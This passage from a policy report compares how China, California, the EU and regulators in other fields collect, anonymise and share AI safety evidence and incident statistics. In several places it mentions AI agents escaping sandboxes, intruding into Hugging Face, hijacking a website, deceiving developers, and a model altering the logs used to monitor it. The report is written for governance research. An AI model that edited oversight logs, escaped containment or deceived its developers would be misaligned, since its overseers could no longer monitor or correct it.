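The overall score can also hide a complete failure on one risk. If 50 of the 2,000 questions concern ethnic hatred, a random sample of 1,000 would contain about 25 of them. A model that failed all 25 and nothing else would score 97.5 per cent.

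A filing number also does not prove that a service passed. Under CSET's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024), a company could test its own service or hire an outside assessor. It marked each requirement as met, not met or not applicable. It could submit a report concluding that it only partly met the requirements, with a plan for meeting the rest. If the company did the assessment itself, its legal representative and the managers responsible for safety and legal compliance had to sign the report. The 2025 standard keeps the pass marks but has no chapter on the report.

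Under the 2022 rules, a provider that used false materials to obtain its algorithm filing loses the filing and, in serious cases, faces a fine of up to 100,000 yuan (about $14,000). The fine is trivial for a large company, but losing the filing could disrupt its whole business.

### Weapons and loss of control

The 31 risks do not include help with making weapons or loss of control of a model. A company might include a question about making a virus under terrorism or "other content prohibited by laws", but the test would record only whether the answer was acceptable, not how much the model helped, which the hypothetical novice study measured. A Chinese filing would also have no place to report that an agent edited its logs or escaped from a sandbox, since the test consists of questions and answers.

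The 2024 document did advise providers to be cautious about AI that might "deceive humans, self-replicate, and self-modify", and to pay attention to malware and to biological and chemical weapons. It attached no test to this advice, and the 2025 standard omits the passage. Chinese officials may still be interested in these dangers. In September 2025 the same standards committee published version 2.0 of its AI Safety Governance Framework, which discusses both loss of control and weapons. The framework is guidance, however, and prescribes no test for a filing.

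Incident reporting has a similar emphasis. The interim measures require providers to report illegal content to the authorities, and general cybersecurity rules in force since November 2025 require network operators to report larger incidents within hours. The cybersecurity rules might cover an intrusion like the one at Hugging Face. An agent that deceived its developer without causing damage would probably fall outside both sets of rules.

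Enforcement has also concentrated on content. *人工智能月刊* (2026), a monthly digest from the law firm Merits & Tree, reports that the CAC acted against more than 14,000 products and removed over six million pieces of illegal information in the first phase of a campaign against AI misuse.

### The public registry and the confidential file

The registry had a public part and a confidential part from the beginning. In August 2022 the CAC published the first 30 entries, with short descriptions of algorithms from companies such as Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent. *What China's Algorithm Registry Reveals about AI Governance*, a Carnegie Endowment paper by Matt Sheehan and Sharon Du from the same year, relied on the registry's instruction manual because most of what companies submitted was not public. According to the manual, companies had to tell the regulator about the datasets behind an algorithm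 and upload a security self-assessment.

Little of what companies file is public. An entry in the algorithm registry names the algorithm, the company and the product, and links to the company's short description of how the algorithm works and what it is for. The list of generative AI services gives only the service, provider, province, filing number and date. The authorities do not publish the self-assessment report or test results.

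Assessors can at least use the lists to count services. By the end of 2025, 748 generative AI services had completed the national filing, 446 of them during that year, according to MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026). Local offices had registered another 435 applications built on filed models. Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration issued filing information for generative AI services* (2026) lists 48 more services for January and February, and a later Digital Policy Alert notice adds 72 for March and April. The total was therefore 868 services by the end of April 2026, alongside 530 registered applications. In July the CAC announced the first filings of seven services that run on phones.

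These totals show how quickly public services are spreading and where their providers are. Beijing accounts for about 30 per cent of filed models, according to the Beijing Municipal Government's *Beijing Ranks First Nationwide in Both AI Model Registration Quantity and Industrial* (2026). The totals are a poor measure of how many powerful models China has, because the list doesn't give training compute and one developer can file several services.

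A request for the confidential file would probably fail. China's regulations on open government information let people ask agencies for records, but an agency must withhold trade secrets if releasing them would harm a company. It can make an exception if the company agrees or if secrecy would seriously damage the public interest. The agency decides whether secrecy would do such damage, and a foreign scientist would have little chance of persuading it.

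### Chinese law on sending evidence abroad

The CAC's most basic obstacle to sharing filings is that the rules contain no clause providing for it. Article 19 of the interim measures requires everyone who takes part in an assessment or inspection to protect the state and commercial secrets they learn, and not to "leak or unlawfully provide" them to others. The 2022 algorithm rules impose a similar duty. The word "unlawfully" implies that some sharing could be lawful, but neither set of rules names a foreign regulator or international body as a permitted recipient. Article 6 of the interim measures encourages international exchange and cooperation on generative AI, which might help an official justify a meeting but is a weak basis for sending a company's test results to Bengio's team.

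China's state-secrets law applies to disclosures to any foreign recipient, including a scientific panel. The revised Law on Guarding State Secrets, in force since May 2024, protects information that the authorities have classified because its release could harm national security or interests. This can include scientific and technical information. Test scores for a consumer chatbot are unlikely to qualify, but an account of how a model could break into a power grid might. The revised law also requires agencies to protect "work secrets", which are unclassified information whose release would harm their work. Illegally giving a state secret to a foreign organisation normally carries five to ten years in prison and can carry a life sentence. An official who wasn't sure whether a file contained a state secret would therefore have a strong reason not to share it.

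Article 36, the best-known restriction in the Data Security Law of 2021, forbids organisations and individuals in China from giving data stored there to foreign judicial or law-enforcement bodies without official approval. It doesn't stop developers from answering questions from scientists working on the UN panel or the International AI Safety Report. But it might apply to the EU's AI Office, which investigates and fines companies. A Chinese developer might need approval before giving the office required documents about a systemic-risk model, which could leave gaps in the office's files.

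Another part of the law does affect assessors, because it requires a company to pass a CAC security review before exporting "important data". Rules from March 2024 eased this requirement. A company has to treat data as important only if the authorities have told it to or have publicly designated the data as important. Data from academic cooperation can also leave China without a review if it contains no personal information or important data.

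These exceptions matter because the developer has its own copy of the assessment. If no state secrets or export-controlled technology were involved, the developer could probably send an assessor its pass rates, and even the questions, without asking the CAC for the official file. Access would then depend mainly on whether the company was willing to share them. An assessor would have to ask for the results for each risk, because a model could score 97.5 per cent overall and still have the failure described above.

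### Voluntary publication and Chinese participation

Chinese developers publish some evidence that the filings don't contain. DeepSeek reported that its V3 model used 37 billion parameters for each token and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. Multiplying these two numbers together and then by six gives an estimate of the training compute, about 3.3 × 10^24 operations, which is a third of the EU's threshold for systemic risk. DeepSeek also released the model's weights, so assessors can commission their own tests. They could apply the Chinese standard, whose method is public, but they would have to write the questions themselves.

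The Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed institute that also develops models, has published the closest match to what assessors need. In July 2025 the laboratory and Concordia AI, a Beijing consultancy, published a framework for managing frontier risks. The laboratory also published a technical report that month on tests of Chinese and foreign models for risks including cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, deception and self-replication. None of the models crossed the laboratory's "red lines". Other scientists can examine the methods and dispute the results, which they can't do with a CAC filing. But the laboratory chose both the tests and the red lines, so the results aren't independent proof that the models are safe.

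This evidence is voluntary and uneven. Seventeen Chinese companies signed a set of AI safety commitments in December 2024, but no law requires them to publish the tests they promised. Assessors who test an open model also learn nothing about any more capable model that its developer may be using in-house.

China takes part in both assessments. Zeng Yi, of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, represented it on the advisory panel for the first full International AI Safety Report, and Andrew Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin of Tsinghua University were senior advisers. The UN panel includes Song Haitao and Wang Jian, the founder of Alibaba's cloud business. These experts can point colleagues to Chinese-language research and explain how the filing system works. Tsinghua, the Academy's Institute of Automation and Alibaba's cloud company helped draft the 2025 standard. But Article 19 would bind a scientist who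 had helped assess a particular service, much as Bengio's duties on the EU's scientific panel bind him.

### Comparison with California and the EU

The table compares the three systems by what the law provides for.

| | California | EU | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the regulator collects | Short incident reports and summaries of risk from internal use | Model Reports from signatories, incident reports, and further documents and tests on demand | Self-assessments of public services, with test results mainly about content |
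| What the public gets | Safety frameworks and transparency reports, with risk summaries from large developers | Training-data summaries, and some shortened safety documents | Names, filing numbers and brief descriptions |
| Who else may see the confidential part | The legislature, the governor, the federal government and state agencies | National authorities, and foreign regulators under a confidentiality arrangement | No foreign or international recipient named in the filing rules |

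China collects more routine test results than California does, and from many more services than the EU's systemic-risk duties cover. For assessing catastrophic risk, however, China's files are much less valuable than the EU's, and its public documents are less useful than California's. Opening the Chinese files would mainly help researchers who study censorship, discrimination or harmful content. Those subjects matter to the UN panel, whose remit is broader than catastrophic risk.

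China could change the rules on access fairly quickly. In July 2026 its main planning agency called for faster work on a national AI law, and Shanghai hosted the signing of an agreement to found a World AI Cooperation Organization, according to Merits & Tree. A national law could authorise the CAC to share files with international bodies, which the present rules don't do. Assessors would still learn little from those files about weapons or loss of control unless the law also required tests for both.

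## Anonymised statistics from regulators

A regulator that cannot share its confidential files can still publish statistics based on them, which any assessor may cite. From 1 January 2027, California's law requires Cal OES to produce an annual report with such statistics on critical safety incidents. The report will probably be public, but so few companies train frontier models that even a single total could reveal one company's figure. Scientists would also learn little from a total alone about how serious the incidents were or what caused them.

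### California's two annual reports

The California Legislature requires the report to contain "anonymized and aggregated information" about the critical safety incidents that Cal OES has reviewed since its previous report. Cal OES must leave out anything that would compromise a developer's trade secrets or cybersecurity, public safety, or US national security, and anything other laws prohibit it from including. It sends the report to the Legislature and the governor.

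The clause doesn't mention publication, but the law requires Cal OES to send the report under section 9795 of the Government Code, which requires state agencies to post their reports to the Legislature on their websites. An earlier version of the bill did mention publication. *SB53 APCP Analysis July 2025* (2025), a committee analysis, describes amendments under which the attorney general would have published one annual summary of incidents and whistleblower reports. The final law uses the words "produce" and "transmit" instead, which might suggest that legislators changed their minds, despite the reference to section 9795.

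Cal OES lists many earlier reports on its *Reports to the Legislature* page, including one on the cybersecurity centre that runs the SB 53 portal. National Law Review's *California's SB 53* (2026) also predicts that the office will publish the incident summaries. If the office did not post its report, an assessor could request it, because SB 53 exempts the filings behind the report from public-records requests but not the report itself.

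The first edition may miss incidents that developers report late in December, since it covers only those that Cal OES has reviewed. It may also include incidents that only members of the public reported, because Cal OES can review their reports too. Unless the statistics separate the two sources, a rise in the total could simply mean that Cal OES had reviewed more reports from the public.

From 2027, the attorney general must produce a similar report on whistleblower disclosures by "covered employees", the staff whose work concerns the risk of critical safety incidents. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) criticises late amendments that narrowed eligibility. A low count might therefore mean that few employees were worried, or that few of the worried ones qualified. If legislators extend protection to contractors and former employees, as Governor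 Newsom's advisers recommended in November, the count could rise without any change in how companies behave.

Anonymity matters even more in this second report, because a mistake could expose an employee who complained. If the attorney general wrote that one employee had complained about a biological risk test, and only four people at the company had worked on such a test, their managers would suspect those four.

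### New York, Illinois and the EU

California, New York and Illinois have all passed laws requiring incident reporting for frontier AI, as AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) notes. When New York's governor signed the RAISE Act, she said the state's new AI office would issue annual reports, which could include incident statistics. The EU's AI Act does not require the AI Office to publish statistics on serious incidents involving general-purpose models, but Article 78 would not normally prevent it from publishing a total that revealed no company's confidential information.

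If several states publish anonymous totals, nobody outside government will be able to add them up reliably, because one incident might appear in every state's report. Totals of 12 in California and 10 in New York could mean anywhere from 12 to 22 different incidents. The states could solve this by giving each incident a shared random number, but they would first have to compare their files.

### How a total can reveal one company's figure

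If only two developers contribute to a total, each can subtract its own figure and learn the other's exactly. Statistical agencies therefore publish a total only if it combines figures from a minimum number of contributors, often three. A total based on the two frontier developers that LawAI counted in January 2026 would fall below that minimum.

Three contributors may not be enough if one of them is much larger than the others. Agencies test for this with the p% rule. Call the total T, the largest contribution x₁ and the second largest x₂. The total is unsafe to publish if

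T − x₁ − x₂ < (p/100) × x₁

The left side is what remains of the total after removing the two largest contributions. The rule is designed for the case where the second-largest contributor tries to estimate the largest contribution, x₁. That contributor can subtract its own figure from the total to get an upper limit for x₁, which is too high by exactly the remainder, so a smaller remainder gives a closer estimate. The agency chooses p according to how close an estimate it will allow.

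Suppose three developers report 9, 2 and 1 incidents, and Cal OES sets p at 15. The remainder after subtracting the two largest counts is 1, which is less than 15 per cent of the largest count (1.35), so the total of 12 is unsafe to publish. The second developer could subtract its own 2 incidents from the total and conclude that the first had no more than 10. The table compares this with two other cases.

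| Incidents by developer | Total | Remainder | 15% of the largest | Result | Second developer's upper limit for the first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9, 2, 1 | 12 | 1 | 1.35 | Unsafe | 10 |
| 5, 4, 3 | 12 | 3 | 0.75 | Safe | 8 |
| 4, 0, 0 | 4 | 0 | 0.6 | Unsafe | 4 |

The first two cases have the same total, so Cal OES could not adopt a simple policy such as publishing any total above ten. The third, in which one company has all the incidents, is perhaps the most realistic for a law with such a high reporting threshold. A rival that reported none could tell from the total that the incidents happened elsewhere. Withholding small totals would not fully hide this if Cal OES still published zeros, because a gap in the table would show that someone had reported an incident.

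SB 53 doesn't define "anonymized" or require Cal OES to apply the p% rule. The rule comes from business surveys, where a close estimate of a rival's sales can be worth money. An estimate that a rival had at most ten incidents is embarrassing to the rival but is unlikely to count as a trade secret, so Cal OES would have a fair case for publishing the figure of 12 anyway. The best argument for caution is that developers may report fewer doubtful cases if they expect the annual report to expose them, since they decide for themselves whether a deception "materially" increased catastrophic risk.

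Descriptions of incidents can identify a company even when the numbers don't. If Cal OES reported that several hundred agents had left a test environment and attacked a company that hosts AI models, readers would recognise the Hugging Face intrusion and identify OpenAI even if its name were removed.

### Why random noise doesn't help

Agencies sometimes protect small figures by adding random noise. The strictest version is differential privacy, a mathematical limit on how much a published result can reveal about any one record. A method is differentially private if, for any two datasets that differ by a single record, no result is more than e^ε times as likely with one as with the other. A smaller ε (epsilon) gives stronger protection. When ε is 0.5, the factor is about 1.65, so a result gives the reader only a weak hint about whether a particular record was in the data.

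For a count, the usual method draws the noise from a Laplace distribution, which has a sharp peak at zero and equal tails. The noise has a standard deviation of √2 × Δ/ε, where Δ is the most that the protected record could change the count.

If the aim is to hide a single incident, Δ is 1 and the standard deviation is √2 × 1/0.5, or about 2.8. Cal OES would then usually publish a number between 6 and 18 in place of the true total of 12. This is a poor statistic, and it doesn't protect the largest developer, which had 9 of the incidents. The guarantee weakens as incidents are added together, so for all 9 the factor is e^4.5, or about 90. Without those 9 the total would have been 3, so a published figure of 13 would be strong evidence that they had happened.

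Δ must be 9 to hide everything about a developer that may contribute 9 incidents. The standard deviation is then about 25, twice the true total, and the published number of incidents would be negative roughly one time in four.

Differential privacy, which adds random noise to statistics, works much better for large populations. The US Census Bureau used it for the 2020 census, where an error of 25 people hardly matters in a city of 300,000. Frontier AI has only a few developers, so the noise needed to hide any one of them distorts the statistics more. The protection also weakens when a developer appears in the statistics every year, because each release reveals more about it.

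### What assessors could learn from a count

Suppose Cal OES accepts the risk and publishes the total of 12, then reports 24 the next year. The news will be that AI incidents have doubled, even if developers' agents worked 40 million hours in the first year and 160 million in the second, which would mean the rate fell from 0.3 to 0.15 incidents per million hours. To tell whether models became safer, an assessor also needs a measure of use, such as hours worked.

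Existing public counts already have this problem. The AI Incident Database, which collects public reports of harm, recorded 233 incidents in 2024 and 362 in 2025, according to Help Net Security's *AI adoption is outpacing the safeguards around it* (2026). That is a 55 per cent increase, but the use of AI also grew quickly in that period. A separate monitor at the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, has recorded an average of more than 300 incidents a month. The two counts differ about tenfold, and a difference that large must come from what each project collects and counts as an incident.

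The same can happen within one company. According to IBTimes UK, California alleges that OpenAI had 27 public incidents and more than 80 in total. The number that met SB 53's definition may be zero. Someone could defend each figure as OpenAI's incident count, but the three would lead an assessor to very different conclusions.

Small counts also vary by chance. If incidents occur independently, a count of 12 in one year is consistent with a long-run average from about 6 to 21 a year. A fall from 12 to 8 would therefore be weak evidence of improvement.

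The total would also leave out severity and cause. Twelve cases of edited logs that staff noticed within minutes are less alarming than one theft of a model's weights. If ten of the 12 incidents came from the same badly configured test environment, there might be only one problem to fix, and governments would need different advice than if the ten failures were unrelated.

#### Would zero reports mean that the models are safe?

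The first annual report could easily contain no incidents. Cal OES decided that the Hugging Face intrusion didn't qualify. Mission Local writes that SB 53 also didn't cover the later disclosures of break-ins by agents at Anthropic and Meta, or an incident in May in which OpenAI's agents hijacked a German website. Since these intrusions are publicly known, a count of zero for 2026 would mainly show that the reporting threshold is high.

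The statistics also depend on developers complying with the law. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy and consumer protection committee, said at the August hearing that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53". Suppose five reportable deceptions happen in a year, and for each one there is a 20 per cent chance that the developer notices it, recognises that it qualifies and reports it. The chance that Cal OES receives no reports is then 0.8^5, or about 33 per cent.

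A reported count of zero is more informative for some kinds of incident than others. If a model's loss of control killed someone, there would probably be a police inquiry or a lawsuit, which would make it hard for the company to stay silent, so an assessor could reasonably believe a report of no deaths. But often only the developer can see that a model has deceived it, so a report of no deceptions depends entirely on the developer's monitoring and honesty.

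Cal OES could make a count of zero easier to interpret by also publishing how many reports it received and how many it judged not to qualify. Receiving no reports would suggest that companies see nothing to report or aren't looking, while receiving thirty that all fell below the threshold would suggest that the definition is too narrow.

### Crash reports from automated vehicles

American road-safety officials have already dealt with most of these problems. In June 2021 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) ordered companies to report certain crashes of vehicles with automated driving or advanced driver assistance. For driver assistance, a crash can be reportable if the system was on at any time in the 30 seconds before impact. This test is much easier to apply than SB 53's "materially increased catastrophic risk", because a car's computer records whether the system was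 on.

NHTSA's first release, in June 2022, covered about ten months and listed 392 crashes involving driver assistance. Tesla accounted for 273, Honda for 90 and the other companies together for 29. The total would have been unsafe to publish without names under the p% rule with p at 15, since 29 is less than 15 per cent of 273 (about 41). Honda could have subtracted its own crashes from the total and worked out that Tesla had at most 302. NHTSA avoided this problem by naming the companies.

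Even with the companies named, their crash counts could not be compared fairly. NHTSA warned that it didn't know how many vehicles each company had on the road or how far they had driven. Many Teslas also send crash data to the company automatically, whereas other manufacturers often learned of a crash only if a customer complained. Tesla therefore looked worst because it had the best information about its crashes. Similarly, an AI developer that monitors its agents closely will find more incidents than one that barely monitors them.

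The data have other known faults. Two companies, such as the manufacturer and the operator of a robotaxi, may report the same crash. Companies can ask NHTSA to withhold their descriptions of a crash as confidential business information, and Tesla has often done so. In June 2025 the agency narrowed the reporting criteria, so a later fall in the count doesn't necessarily mean fewer crashes.

Even so, the reports have been useful to researchers who could find a denominator, such as miles driven. Waymo, which runs robotaxis, publishes how many miles its cars drive without a human at the wheel. Waymo's researchers combined 56.7 million of these miles with its crash reports to compare its crash rates with those of human drivers. Critics can therefore examine a specific rate, even if they dispute the choice of human drivers for the comparison. AI developers publish nothing equivalent for their agents.

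### Better designs for AI statistics

Cal OES could start with fixed categories. The law's four kinds of critical safety incident are an obvious set, and the reporting form already asks whether an incident involved internal use. Adding questions about how the developer discovered the incident and how long that took would help assessors a great deal. If developers found most incidents by accident, they probably missed many more.

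Categories make anonymity harder, however, because they divide a small total into smaller ones. Twelve incidents in four categories average three per category, and a single company might account for every incident in some categories. Cal OES would have to publish a few broad tables and resist requests to cross-tabulate them.

Pooling several years can help only if the same developer doesn't dominate every year. If three developers report 9, 2 and 1 incidents in the first year, 3, 6 and 4 in the second, and 2, 4 and 7 in the third, their three-year totals are 14, 12 and 12. The remainder is 12, far above 15 per cent of 14, so the combined total of 38 is safe. If they report 9, 2 and 1 every year, the pooled figures are 27, 6 and 3, and the total is as unsafe as before. The periods also must not overlap, because anyone with the totals for 2027–2028 and 2027–2029 can subtract the first from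 the second to get the figure for 2029.

Exposure data would help assessors most. Developers could tell Cal OES how many hours their agents had worked or how many tasks they had attempted. Because these figures are commercially sensitive, the office could publish only a rounded rate across all developers, such as 0.3 incidents per million agent-hours. CalMatters reports that California's November recommendations would also require developers to disclose how much computing they use to automate AI development. Dividing incidents during internal use by that figure could give a rough rate.

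#### Narratives

With so few incidents, short accounts of what happened may be more useful than a table. In aviation, NASA has run the Aviation Safety Reporting System since 1976. Pilots, air traffic controllers and others now send it roughly 100,000 confidential reports of mistakes and near misses a year. Analysts remove names, airlines and other identifying details before a report enters the public database. The aviation regulator generally doesn't penalise people for an accidental violation if they report it within ten days, which gives them a strong reason to do so.

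NASA warns users that the reports are voluntary and can't show how common a problem is. If 50 pilots report that a runway sign confused them, it confused at least 50, but the true number might be 60 or 6,000. The reports are good for learning how errors happen, and the person who made the error often describes it.

For the hypothetical log-editing incident, Cal OES might publish this:

> During routine coding work, a model altered logs that its developer used to monitor it. Staff found the changes two weeks later, while investigating an unrelated fault. The model had permission to write to the logs but did not need it.

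An assessor could cite this as a documented case, and other developers could check their own permissions the same day. It gives away no training method. But the developer would be easier to identify than a pilot, because there are only a few possible companies and hundreds of thousands of pilots. Cal OES would also need more information than the four items on its form, and staff with the expertise to judge which details were safe to publish. Bommasani and colleagues warned that governments might struggle to define adverse events clearly and to find the resources to monitor the reports, according to Inside Global Tech's *California Frontier AI Working Group Issues Final Report on Frontier Model Regulation* (2025).

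#### Consent

Statistical agencies can sometimes publish an unsafe total if the company at risk agrees. In the example of 9, 2 and 1 incidents, the first developer's consent would be enough, because the total of 12 doesn't expose the other two to the same degree. The first developer can subtract its own 9 and see that the others had 3 between them, but it can't tell how many each had.

Even when developers consent to the release of a total, one of them can expose another's figure by publishing its own. If the first developer announced that it had reported 9 incidents, the second, which had reported 2, could subtract both figures from the total of 12 and learn that the third had reported exactly 1. This could easily happen, because AI companies have begun to publish their own lists of incidents. Cal OES should therefore ask developers what they intend to disclose before it decides what is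 safe to release.

The simplest solution would be for all the developers to publish their own counts, using the same definitions and dates. They don't need Cal OES's permission, and nobody would have to worry about a company's count being worked out by subtracting the others from a total. A company with a high count would be tempted to drop out, but the group is so small that its absence would be obvious.

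Whichever design California chooses, Cal OES should keep reporting the original four kinds of incident on a separate line when the law changes. CalMatters reports that advocates of tougher regulation want the definition of an incident widened to cover more losses of control. If legislators do this, the total will jump for reasons unrelated to safety, which could cause a false alarm.

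## How regulators in other fields pool confidential national data

One regulator's statistics cover only the companies that report to it. Regulators of banks, medicines and nuclear plants get a wider view by sending confidential national data to shared international hosts. These systems took years to build, and none gives outsiders all its data. The International Monetary Fund (IMF), for example, receives only combined figures from the system for banks. The systems still show what governments had to agree on before they would share data, most of which they have not agreed on for AI.

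### Banking: the International Data Hub

When Lehman Brothers and the insurer AIG ran into trouble in 2008, each supervisor knew how much its own banks stood to lose, but nobody knew the total. Suppose banks in each of three countries have bought $4 billion of protection against losses from the same insurer, which can pay out only $5 billion. Each national supervisor sees a claim that the insurer could pay, and only someone with all three files can see that it might owe $12 billion.

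Supervisors began pooling lists of their banks' largest exposures late that year. *Remarks at the BIS International Data Hub 10th Anniversary Conference* (Hsu, 2023) traces the method to the mid-2000s, when staff at two American agencies compared notes and made a simple table with a row for each bank and a column for each insurer. In 2009 the G20 called for a better permanent system. That system opened in March 2013 as the International Data Hub at the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), a Basel institution owned by central banks.

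Banks report to their home supervisors, who check the data and send it to Basel. *Overview of data on G-SIFIs* (Oung, 2013) reports that the first phase covered each bank's 50 largest credit exposures, with a delay of three days. Later phases added the banks' main sources of funding and then their balance sheets, broken down by country, sector, instrument, currency and maturity. Hsu reports that 30 banks from 11 jurisdictions were contributing by October 2023. They included 25 of the banks that regulators class as globally systemically important, more than 80 per cent of that group.

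Supervisors and central banks share confidential data under a memorandum of understanding, not a treaty between governments. The memorandum restricts the information to specific purposes, such as supervision (Tracy 2016, *FSB Working Group on Data Gaps Implementation*). It depends on each country's laws allowing its supervisor to share. Participants also assessed one another's confidentiality rules before joining, according to Tissot and Bese Goksu in *Monitoring systemic institutions for the analysis of micro-macro linkages and network effects*.

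Each jurisdiction has one vote on the governing group, which decides unanimously. This reassures contributors but makes change difficult. If each of 11 jurisdictions independently had a 95 per cent chance of approving a proposal, all 11 would approve it only about 57 per cent of the time (0.95^11).

Supervisors regularly receive standard reports that name the banks. Access to the underlying data requires the home authority's consent. The IMF and a few other international institutions sometimes receive special reports with combined figures, but only if all the home authorities approve. These institutions are in the position most like that of AI assessors. The BIS says that nobody outside these authorities and institutions can have the data, though it does publish banking totals by country from a related collection.

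The system produced its first data more than three years after the G20's request, even though supervisors already had a simpler version. Only supervisors could see the reports in 2013, and in 2017 the governing group was still settling the practical details of what the IMF and other international institutions would receive. The balance-sheet phase, tentatively planned for late 2015, had not yet begun in 2017. The organisers also postponed a plan to add insurance companies.

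Some of the most important banks don't have to report to the Data Hub because their headquarters are in jurisdictions outside the project. The data that banks do report can identify their trading partners, whose own supervisors may never have agreed to the arrangement.

### Drug safety: VigiBase

The World Health Organization (WHO) started its drug-monitoring programme with ten countries in 1968, after the sedative thalidomide caused severe birth defects in thousands of children. The Uppsala Monitoring Centre in Sweden runs the programme's database, VigiBase. Doctors, patients and drug companies report suspected side effects to their national authorities, and a national centre in each country sends the reports to VigiBase.

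The programme is looser than the banking system. According to Uppsala Monitoring Centre's *Being a member of the WHO Programme for International Drug Monitoring*, it asks members to send reports at least every quarter in a standard electronic format. In return, members can search the whole database, use the centre's software and get early warning of possible dangers. This appeals even to a small country, because a rare side effect might appear only twice in its own reports but 200 times in the shared database.

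Access to VigiBase has three levels:

- National centres can examine individual cases from other members.
- Outside researchers can request an extract. It leaves out narratives, medical histories and laboratory tests, and gives age groups and regions in place of exact ages and countries, according to Uppsala Monitoring Centre's *VigiBase Custom Searches*.
- The public can look up totals for each drug on a website called VigiAccess.

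*Global patterns and trends in spontaneous reporting systems* (Panajotovikj and Mestres, 2026) found that VigiBase held 42.4 million reports from more than 160 countries at the end of 2025. About 70 per cent of them had arrived since 2016, when the programme was already nearly half a century old.

The study also shows the problems with pooling reports from many countries. Removing duplicates reduced the total to 39.5 million reports. More than half of the main American drug database is also in VigiBase, so a researcher who added the two would count millions of cases twice. Excluding reports on COVID-19 vaccines, the Americas supplied 43.7 per cent of reports and the WHO's African region 1.6 per cent. These shares reflect which countries report much more than where drugs cause harm.

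VigiBase also lacks a denominator, since nobody tells it how many people took each drug. Researchers partly get around this by comparing the mix of reports. The proportional reporting ratio is

PRR = (a/A) ÷ (c/C)

where A is the number of reports about one drug, a is how many of them mention a particular reaction, and C and c are the same figures for all other drugs. If 30 of 200 reports about a drug mention liver damage (15 per cent), compared with 60 of 2,000 reports about other drugs (3 per cent), the ratio is 5. Panajotovikj and Mestres count a ratio as a warning signal if at least five reports support it and its 95 per cent confidence interval lies above 1. In this example the interval runs from about 3.3 to 7.6, so someone should investigate the drug.

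An AI regulator could make the same calculation with models in place of drugs and log-editing in place of liver damage. The calculation would need hundreds of reports, but frontier developers may file only a handful a year under present definitions. Closer monitoring would also make a developer look worse, as it does with raw counts. The Uppsala centre advises researchers to use VigiBase to generate hypotheses, not to test them, and the same advice would apply to AI reports.

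A voluntary programme also depends on its largest members staying. The United States left the WHO in January 2026, according to HHS's *United States Completes WHO Withdrawal* (2026). AABB's *US Completes Withdrawal From WHO* (2026) reports that American officials began moving joint work to direct arrangements with other countries. If the United States also stopped sending drug reports, the damage would be serious, because about 11.1 million of VigiBase's 39.5 million reports are also in the American drug database, though some of those came from other countries.

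### Nuclear power: the International Reporting System

The nuclear system began as an exchange among members of the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency around 1980. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) extended it to its own members in 1983, and the two bodies now run it together as the International Reporting System for Operating Experience. More than 30 countries take part, including China, Russia and the United States, and they have filed more than 4,000 reports.

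Plant operators report events to their national regulator. A national coordinator, usually at the regulator, picks the events with lessons for other countries and writes them up. Each report describes what happened, what caused it and what the plant changed afterwards, so it contains far more than the four items on California's AI form.

Countries take part voluntarily, but a treaty supports the system. Article 19 of the Convention on Nuclear Safety, in force since 1996, requires each party to make sure that operators report significant incidents to the regulator and that important lessons reach international bodies and other countries through existing channels. The article lets each country decide which lessons are important.

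Regulators and approved users at plant operators and technical organisations can read the full reports. The two agencies withhold them from the public to encourage countries to describe their mistakes frankly. About every three years, the agencies publish a digest of the main lessons, generally without naming the plants.

The Three Mile Island nuclear accident in the United States shows why regulators want reports of near misses. In September 1977, a relief valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio, and the operators misread the water level and cut back the emergency cooling. They recovered in time, and nobody was hurt. Eighteen months later, a similar valve stuck open at Three Mile Island, the operators made a similar mistake, and part of the reactor core melted. A rule that covered only harmful events, like the EU's definition of a serious incident for AI, would not have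 required a report on the Davis-Besse event.

The nuclear system has two main weaknesses. Countries choose what to submit, so the number of reports is useless for comparing them. A country with few reports may have safe plants or a regulator that is reluctant to report. The digests are also slow to appear, and the one for 2015–2017 came out in 2020. That delay matters little for a reactor that runs for 40 years, but an AI model might have been out of use for two years by the time a similar digest was published.

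### Conditions for pooling AI data

In all three fields, national authorities collect the data under their own laws, fill in a common form and get something back for contributing. They also trust the host and agree on limits to how others may use the data. AI regulators meet these conditions only in part.

The clearest obstacle to sharing data across borders is legal. SB 53's list of recipients leaves out foreign bodies, Article 78(5) of the AI Act covers only foreign regulators, and China's filing rules name no foreign recipient. The Irving Fisher Committee's *Data-sharing* (2015), a study by central bank statisticians, warns that authorities sometimes share data without an explicit legal framework, which produces uneven access that can be disastrous in a crisis. Its advice mainly concerns sharing within one country, where the legal problems are easier.

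Governments also lack a common reporting form. Bank supervisors mostly had to agree on categories, because banks already measured loans in money, but AI regulators disagree about what to count. In the log-editing case, for example, California might require a report and the EU might not. If both sent their files to a shared host, it would record one incident in California and none in the EU, although the same model was in use in both.

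Reciprocity is even harder to achieve, because so few countries are home to frontier developers. In banking, each of the 11 jurisdictions supplies data that the others want. In an AI pool, Kenya or Brazil could offer very little data on how developers train and test their models. The United States and China, which have the most to offer, would give much more than they received.

The EU has files on foreign models because it regulates any company that sells there. It could offer another regulator its Model Reports on American models, though the American government might object to Europeans sharing its companies' secrets. Any country with users can also report harm. Brazilian hospitals and Kenyan banks, for example, will see failures of AI agents that developers don't. A pool of these harm reports would resemble VigiBase, while a pool of developers' test results would resemble the Data Hub.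 Governments could start with harm reports because more countries can supply them and they contain fewer trade secrets.

A host for pooled data must be acceptable to the contributors and able to resist demands for its files. The BIS's agreement with Switzerland makes its archives inviolable, so a court cannot simply order it to hand over a bank's data. The UN has similar protection under a 1946 convention. Britain's AI Security Institute, which hosts the Safety Report, is subject to Britain's freedom-of-information law. That law exempts information another state supplied in confidence, but Chinese officials might still hesitate to send files to a British department. The OECD has much more experience with statistics than with security, and China isn't a member.

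Limits on how shared reports are used matter more for AI than for drugs, because the regulators receiving them may be able to punish the company. A developer that told one regulator about an escaped agent would worry that the AI Office might use the report to fine it. A memorandum could restrict the use of reports to research and safety warnings. The AI Office might find such a limit hard to accept, because it would have to ignore evidence of a breach or find the same evidence independently.

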